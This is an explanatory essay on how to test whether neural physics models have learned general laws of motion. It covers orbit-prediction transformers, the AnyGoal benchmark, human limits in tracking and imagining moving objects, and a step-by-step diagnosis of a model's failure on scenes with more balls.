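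A score that counts only collisions ignores balls that should have missed each other. A model that made balls bounce whenever they came close would get every real collision right and receive no penalty for the false ones. A tester can catch this by scoring near misses separately. Rebounds off walls also need their own score, since a model can predict them without having learned how one ball affects another.

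### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Even a model that predicts every kind of event accurately may be using the wrong rule. The history of astronomy offers an example. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects, moons and comets:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

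In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The model received the positions of the sun and planets as a sequence, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict what came next.

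Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even after a 100-step rollout, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

The researchers then trained the model further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

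For comparison, a simple prediction method received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples. This shows that the examples contained enough information for a learner that knew the true state to recover the law.

That learner had an easier task, though, because it received the masses directly. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer couldn't work out the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training, so that only the distance varied within a system. The transformer still had to link those values to the right system.

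The strange formulas show that the transformer's force predictions don't follow an inverse-square law, but not that it computes cosines of masses, because a search for a formula will return one even when the predictions are just inaccurate. A second experiment, using pairs of bodies closer in mass, also failed to recover Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from particular design choices, including the rounding of coordinates. The transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each of the 7,000 rounded values, so it has to learn from the data which values are close together. In the trained model, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't calculate distances or forces reliably.

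Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler problem, one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and gave them exact coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the models better at correcting their own errors in a rollout. They then varied how many earlier positions the models could use, and tested whether linear readouts could recover the force on the planet or the shape of its ellipse.

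| Positions the model can use | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given a long history seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, while the one given only two positions seemed to calculate the force. The model with the long history predicted future positions more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Selecting the model with the lowest error would therefore have favored the one further from Newton's law.

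Their result again raises the question of what the designer supplied. Two successive positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity. In Newtonian mechanics, these and the force determine what happens next, so limiting the model to two positions builds in part of the theory. Liu and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, and it is weaker than supplying the law of gravity. Lemos and colleagues had built in more in 2023, when they recovered the law of gravity from orbits using a graph network that already contained Newton's laws of motion.

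Liu's separate essay, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, disputes that using ellipses is a failure. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a familiar curve. When the only task is to predict single orbits, several theories may do equally well, and more varied tasks are needed to tell them apart. For example, continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion.

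Adding bodies could provide such a task, but only if they affect one another. Three bodies of similar mass don't generally follow ellipses, so a model that had learned only ellipses should fail. But the main experiment by Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets because they are so small. A model that continued each planet's ellipse separately could predict 20 planets as well as ten without representing any force. They did not run this test, but a model could pass it using a rule that is useless for interacting bodies.

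Interaction between the objects doesn't remove the problem entirely. A model that passes on eight balls could still have learned a rule that fails on nine, for the same reason that Ejaz and Bareinboim give in their theorem on unseen layouts.

### When only the number changes

Suppose a model is trained on scenes with four equal balls that move along a line and lose no energy when they collide, and it learns the rule "exchange velocities". That rule also correctly predicts pairwise collisions among eight or 800 equal balls, but it fails when the masses differ. If a 1 kg ball moving at 2 metres per second hits a 3 kg ball at rest, the lighter ball should bounce back at 1 metre per second and the heavier one should move forward at the same speed. The model would predict that the lighter ball stops and the heavier one moves off at 2 metres per second.

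Experiments that vary the masses in training exclude a rule this crude, but only within the range of masses they cover. Battaglia and colleagues used balls of 0.75 to 1.25 kg, however many balls there were, so their results provide little evidence of how the network would handle a 3 kg ball. In the string simulations, every spring had the same stiffness, so the network could have learned that one value as a constant.

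Models can fail even when masses, forces and the number of objects all stay the same. Nam and colleagues found this with AnyGoal, their October 2026 benchmark, in which models are trained on recordings of an expert and tested on new combinations of familiar states and actions.

The benchmark has four training tasks and eight new ones. Nam and colleagues tested five models that read images and three that received the true state. The table shows results for one of the true-state models, a transformer. Planning success is the share of trials in which a planner reached the goal using the model's predictions. The last column gives the model's error on the new task, five time steps ahead, as a multiple of its error on the training task.

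| Training task | New task | Planning success | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | Follow a different route | 100% → 100% | 0.05 |
| Push a block to a target | Move without touching the block | 93% → 100% | 1.2 |
| Push a block to a target | Place the block crosswise over the target | 93% → 71% | 476 |
| Push a block to a target | Push the block away from the target | 93% → 81% | 52 |
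| Insert a peg into a slot | Move without touching the peg | 74% → 92% | 1.5 |
| Insert a peg into a slot | Pull the peg out | 74% → 17% | 54 |
| Move a cube with a gripper | Move the gripper alone | 30% → 95% | 14 |
| Move a cube with a gripper | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 30% → 19% | 940 |

The largest multiples look worse than they are because the original errors were tiny. On the cube task, the transformer's error rose from 0.000056 to about 0.05. Another true-state model already had an error of about 0.05 on the original cube task. With the new grip, its error fell by 42%, but its planning success also fell, from 25% to 19%. The planning results are more consistent because all three true-state models did worse on all four new tasks that required moving an object.

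The models that read images had further problems. When the task was to avoid the block, the true-state models succeeded at least 99% of the time. But the success rate of LeWorldModel, which learns to read images and predict motion together, fell from 85% to 27%, and that of DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image reader, fell from 74% to 11%. These two models probably had trouble reading unfamiliar arrangements of familiar objects. A third image model stayed at 85%. When the task was to pull out the peg, four of the five image models got worse, and the fifth improved only from 2% to 9%.

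One likely cause is that the expert in the recordings nearly always moves towards the block when it is far from it. A model can therefore predict the next state from the expert's habits and ignore the action it receives. Nam and colleagues show that such a model can have zero error on the recordings if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

To look for this shortcut, they kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as they would expect from a model that partly ignores the action. They caution that a weak response doesn't necessarily mean a wrong prediction.

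The way researchers set up simulated scenes can create patterns similar to an expert's habits, even when no expert controls the objects, as with bouncing balls. If every simulated planet started at the right speed for a stable orbit, a model could learn what stable orbits look like instead of how gravity works. Battaglia and colleagues reduced this risk by starting half of their gravity scenes with random velocities.

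AnyGoal shows that a model can have access to the true state, predict very accurately on its training task, and still fail when familiar states and actions are combined in new ways. A count test that draws its larger scenes in the same way as the training scenes may never expose this failure. AnyGoal doesn't show that a model that passed a count test would fail on new goals, because it didn't run one on any of its eight models. None of the eight is built around a shared function for pairs of objects either, and an interaction network, which is, might handle contact better.

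### Tests that would strengthen a pass

A tester could start by changing the masses along with the number of balls. One version would leave certain combinations out of training, such as a heavy ball hitting a light one, and include them in the eight-ball scenes. A harder version would use masses outside the training range. Failure there would be less surprising, because neural networks often extrapolate nonlinear relationships badly.

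Changing the forces requires more care, because nobody can predict motion under an unknown force. The model needs some information about what has changed. In their string simulations, Battaglia and colleagues varied the strength of gravity from 5 to 30 metres per second squared and gave it to the network as an input. A tester could set gravity to zero or make it point upwards. Or the tester could give the model a few examples of motion under the new force and see how well it generalizes from them, much as Vafa and colleagues did with force predictions.

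Interventions test whether the model has learned the right causes. In an eight-ball scene, the tester could change one ball's velocity and check which predictions change. At the next time step, only that ball and any ball it touches should move differently. Removing a distant ball should change nothing at first. A model with the mistaken gravity rule described earlier, in which each ball adds to the others' fall, would fail this check because the remaining balls would immediately fall more slowly. The Flip Test similarly moved objects slightly past a tipping point.

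Conserved quantities can be checked even when the model doesn't follow the true path, so chaos matters less. A collision between two balls should leave their total momentum unchanged, and their total kinetic energy should stay the same or fall. In the example with unequal balls, the rule "exchange velocities" triples both totals.

But conservation isn't enough, because a model that lets balls pass through each other conserves momentum and energy perfectly. A tester should combine this check with a collision-only score, and should run it on the model's own rollouts. Battaglia and colleagues trained a version of the interaction network to estimate potential energy, and its error for gravitating bodies was 1.4, compared with 19 for an unstructured network. This shows that the network can learn to calculate an energy, but not that its simulations conserve one.

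Finally, a comparison model without the built-in structure would help distinguish what the structured model learned from what its designer supplied. The comparison model should first match the structured model on four balls, even if it needs far more data, because otherwise its failure on eight would be uninformative. If it also passed on eight, the structured model's pass would be less attributable to the shared pair function. If it failed, the tester could restore one assumption at a time, such as sharing the function between pairs or adding up the effects, to find out which made the difference.

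## If a model fails, does it lack an understanding of physics?

A model may have learned exactly how two balls rebound and still fail with eight, because applying a rule to many objects at once takes more than knowing the rule. People, for example, can judge quite well when one hidden ball will hit the ground, but do badly when there are two.

### Knowing a rule and applying it many times

Someone who knows how to multiply may get 4,738 × 9,216 wrong without paper, because there are too many intermediate results to remember. Pencil and paper fix this without teaching the person any arithmetic, but they don't help someone who never learned to carry.

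A model might fail a count test because it hasn't learned the law or because it can't handle that many objects. If models that have learned the law often fail for the second reason, a bad score is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the law. The same is true of a pass as evidence that a model has learned the law, if models without it often pass.

### How many moving objects people can handle

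Psychologists have studied how many visible objects people can track. In a typical experiment, several identical discs appear on a screen, a few light up briefly as targets, and then all the discs move. When they stop, the viewer has to identify the targets. Early research put the limit at four, but in later experiments, people could track eight or nine objects if they moved slowly and perhaps only one if they moved fast.

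In *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026), 17 people tracked four of eight discs for four seconds. They picked out all four targets in 97% of trials at the slowest speed, 90% at twice that speed and 82% at nearly three times that speed. In a second experiment, 41 people tracked four of 8, 12 or 16 discs. Their accuracy in judging whether a disc was a target fell from 86% to 81% and then 77% as the number of discs rose.

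The targets and the other discs flickered at different rates, which produced matching rhythms in the viewers' brain activity, so the researchers could measure how much more strongly the brain responded to the targets. This difference did not shrink when the discs moved faster or when there were more of them. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, it did shrink when people had to track more targets. Similar drops in accuracy can therefore come from spreading attention over more targets or from applying the same attention to a harder display. The brain measurements come only from trials that people got right, so they don't show what happens when someone loses a target.

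Tracking visible discs requires little physics. Imagining how hidden objects move is closer to a rollout, and people seem to manage far fewer objects when they do it. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people in total. Participants watched a ball bounce until it vanished, continued its motion in their minds, and judged when it would land. With one ball, their estimates were close to the truth. With two, a model that moves one ball at a time fitted their answers better than a model that moves both together.

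Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four objects, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). The problem remained when they simplified the physics and when they offered people money for correct answers. Strong cues that made the two balls seem like a group reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

People did much better when both balls stayed in view until they landed. This shows that people can follow two balls and report on both, though it doesn't test physical prediction. Since they could also predict one hidden ball, they probably struggle to imagine two motions at once.

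People still manage in cluttered places, perhaps because they leave most objects out of their mental simulations. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people simulate a short way ahead, look for objects that are about to matter, add only those, and gradually forget the ones they no longer need.

The researchers tested this idea on earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze and had to move the mouse over hidden walls to reveal them. In two experiments, the model's predictions of which walls people would reveal had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with their behaviour. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model, which chooses the set of walls most useful for the plan.

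This method also suits the researchers' physics task, in which a single ball falls through fixed obstacles. It would probably help less with eight moving balls, because any of them might soon matter.

### Do people have the rule in the first place?

The comparison with people assumes that they have a general grasp of how objects move. The intuitive physics engine described earlier would give them this grasp by simulating events in the mind. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) use three experiments to argue against this account.

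In the first experiment, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and chose which of four pictures showed it after it collapsed. The wrong pictures had missing or extra blocks, or blocks of the wrong shape or colour. People got 6.33 out of 14 questions right on average, compared with 3.5 for guessing. Even when each wrong picture had three blocks missing, they were right only 69% of the time. A simulation that starts with ten blocks should end with ten, so people who mentally simulate the collapse should find these questions easy.

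In the second, 60 people watched the start of two separate chains of events, such as two balls rolling down different ramps, and judged which ball would land first. They averaged 4.77 correct answers out of 12, which is worse than guessing. The researchers designed the scenes to mislead, so the result doesn't show how well people judge ordinary scenes. But a simulation that moves everything forward together should still get the order right. Someone who imagines one ball at a time could easily lose track of the order, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

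In the third experiment, another 60 people saw a cannonball flying towards a falling pink ball. They judged how likely the pink ball was to land on grass, and how likely it was to be hit by the cannonball and then land on grass. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but people rated it 7.3 percentage points higher on average. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues extended this finding in *Broken Physics* (2020) with an experiment on 180 people.

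Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, think people do simulate these scenes but sometimes leave out the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Let s be the probability that they include it, H a hit, and G the pink ball landing on grass. Their judgement of G is then

s × [P(H) P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

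For example, suppose a hit has probability 0.9, and the pink ball lands on grass with probability 0.8 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. A full simulation gives 0.73 for landing on grass and 0.72 for a hit followed by landing on grass. If s is 0.87, the estimate for landing on grass falls to about 0.65. The estimate for a hit followed by landing on grass stays at 0.72 because that question mentions the cannonball, so people wrongly judge the combination to be more likely than landing on grass alone.

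Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 people with 15 scenes. The best-fitting value of s was 0.87. With only s adjusted, the predicted gaps between the two judgements correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. The error appeared in scenes like those from the earlier study, but not on average across all 15. This suggests that people could use the collision rule but sometimes didn't apply it.

It is less clear how this would explain people's trouble with missing blocks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says there is still no strong consensus on how people reason about physics. In the tower experiment, half the participants said they had used rules of thumb, 19 described simulating or visualising the fall, and 20 described both. If people mostly use rules of thumb, their failures could reflect those rules as well as limited capacity. But the results with one and two hidden balls show that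 people who can accurately predict one object can't necessarily predict two, even when both objects follow the same laws.

### Does a computer model have a similar limit?

Human memory limits are a poor explanation for an interaction network's failures, because the network doesn't tire or lose information about the first ball by the time it processes the eighth.

The limit on human imagination also doesn't seem to come from a lack of examples, since people see many things move at once every day. But if a model does well up to the number of objects it was trained on and fails just above that number, the simplest explanation is that it has fitted its training scenes.

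People can sometimes handle more items than they practised with. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, people predicted where a figure would end up on a track, using symbols that each stood for an arithmetic step, such as "add one". Those who had practised with one symbol at a time did better on three-symbol tests than those who had practised with three. The task involves no physics, and it put less strain on memory than imagining two balls at once, because people could work through the symbols in order.

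However, some models have capacity limits, such as too few slots, too few rounds of message passing, or attention that spreads too thinly over many objects. Unlike with human limits, researchers can find many of these by inspecting the model's design.

### What the error curve can show

A tester can look for a capacity limit by plotting error against the number of balls. Suppose two models are trained on scenes with three to five balls, and the tester has already allowed for the extra difficulty of crowded scenes. The errors below are invented.

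| Balls | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 6.0 |

Model A's error rises by about 30% with each extra ball, both within the training range and beyond it, as we would expect if every object added to a load that the model handles imperfectly. Model B's error is nearly flat from three to five balls, then more than doubles at six. It is also higher with two balls than with three, which a capacity limit can't explain. Model B has probably fitted the specific numbers of balls it was trained on.

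Testing on fewer balls is therefore a cheap and useful check. In the *RigLSTM* comparison described earlier, it pointed to fitting.

But a sudden break in the curve can also come from a capacity limit. Wang and Ullman, in *Resource bounds on mental simulations*, asked people to judge when a stream of water would fill a container. Their judgements changed in character once the filling time passed a certain point. This point was about 5 seconds for people who could remember five digits in a row and about 10 seconds for those who could remember nine. The estimates for each group were uncertain, but across all groups the change came about 1.3 seconds later for each extra digit.

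Wang and Ullman explain this with a model that simulates water using a fixed number of particles, which it has to reuse when they run out. Similarly, a video model with exactly as many slots as there were objects in its training scenes could do well up to that number and fail when one more is added. Fitting can also produce a gradual rise in error, as with the mistaken gravity rule described earlier, where each extra ball adds the same amount.

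The shape of the error curve is only a clue. A better test is to retrain the model on different numbers of balls without changing its design. If model B has fitted the numbers of balls it was trained on, training it on five to seven should move the jump in error from six balls to eight. If its design limits it to five balls, the error should still jump at six.

The within-count error also helps distinguish a built-in limit from fitting to the training count. A built-in limit affects a model trained on eight balls as well as one trained on four, so it raises both the within-count error and the transfer error, while fitting raises only the transfer error.

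### Finding the cause of a failure

When a model trained on four balls fails on eight, a tester can narrow down the cause in six steps:

1. Replace perception with true states. If the dynamics model accepts only slots, the tester can make each slot from an image of one ball by itself. If the error disappears, the model was misreading the scene. Any error that remains comes from the dynamics model.
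2. Go back to video and raise the number of slots. If the error falls, the model had too few places to store objects. If it rises, the dynamics model may be struggling to add up more effects than it did in training, as probably happened when van Steenkiste and colleagues removed their model's learned weights.
3. Test one step from true states before trying long rollouts. If single steps are as accurate as those of a model trained on eight balls, the rule has carried over, and the rollouts are probably failing because small errors grow.
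4. Hold density fixed by using a larger box. If the error disappears, the model can handle eight balls but not the crowding. If the error stays, the number of balls is probably the problem.
5. Retrain on two or more counts, such as three and five. If the model now copes with eight, its design can support a more general rule, but the four-ball scenes weren't enough for it to learn one. If it still fails, the tester can check whether the break has moved with the training range.
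6. Fine-tune briefly on eight-ball scenes and find how few are enough to match a model trained on eight. If a few dozen are enough, when training from scratch takes thousands, the model had already learned most of what it needed. If it needs nearly as many as training from scratch, little of what it learned from four balls was useful for eight. The tester should then try twelve balls, in case the model has merely fitted eight as well.

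A quick recovery in the last step doesn't prove that the model's physics was right, because a few examples might correct even the mistaken gravity rule, which is wrong about what makes balls fall.

### An invented failure

In an invented example, a model with five slots is trained on videos of four balls. After a ten-frame rollout, its predicted positions are off by an average of 0.3 ball radii with four balls and 3.0 with eight. A model with the same design but nine slots, trained on videos of eight balls, is off by an average of 0.9 ball radii with eight.

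The tester first gives the four-ball model the true states, and its error on eight balls falls from 3.0 to 1.4, so more than half of the error came from reading the video. The tester then goes back to video but raises the number of slots to nine, and the error is 1.8, so most of the error from reading the video came from having too few slots.

The remaining error of 1.4 is more than twice the eight-ball model's error of 0.6 when that model also receives true states. To find out why, the tester measures how accurately each model predicts the change in a colliding ball's velocity over one step.

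| Test from true states | Trained on four | Trained on eight |
|---|---|---|
| Four balls, usual box | 5% error | 5% error |
| Eight balls, usual box | 12% error | 6% error |
| Eight balls, larger box | 6% error | 6% error |

The four-ball model is worse even over a single step, so growing errors in the rollout can't fully explain the gap. But the gap disappears in the larger box, which suggests that crowding is the cause. When the tester scores collisions by type, the model does well on those between two balls and badly on those among three.

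Retraining on three and five balls lowers the error in the usual box from 12% to 8%, perhaps because five-ball scenes contain more pile-ups. Fine-tuning the original model on 50 eight-ball scenes lowers the error to 6%, while training from scratch takes 20,000 scenes to reach the same error. The fine-tuned model does nearly as well on twelve balls.

This model has learned how two balls collide. It failed partly because it had too few slots and partly because it hadn't learned what happens when three balls collide at once, which is a real gap in its understanding of physics.

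The same initial failure could have had a different cause. Suppose the error had stayed at 12% in the larger box, retraining had only moved the point of failure from five balls to six, and fine-tuning had taken 15,000 scenes. The tester should then conclude that the model had mostly fitted four-ball scenes.
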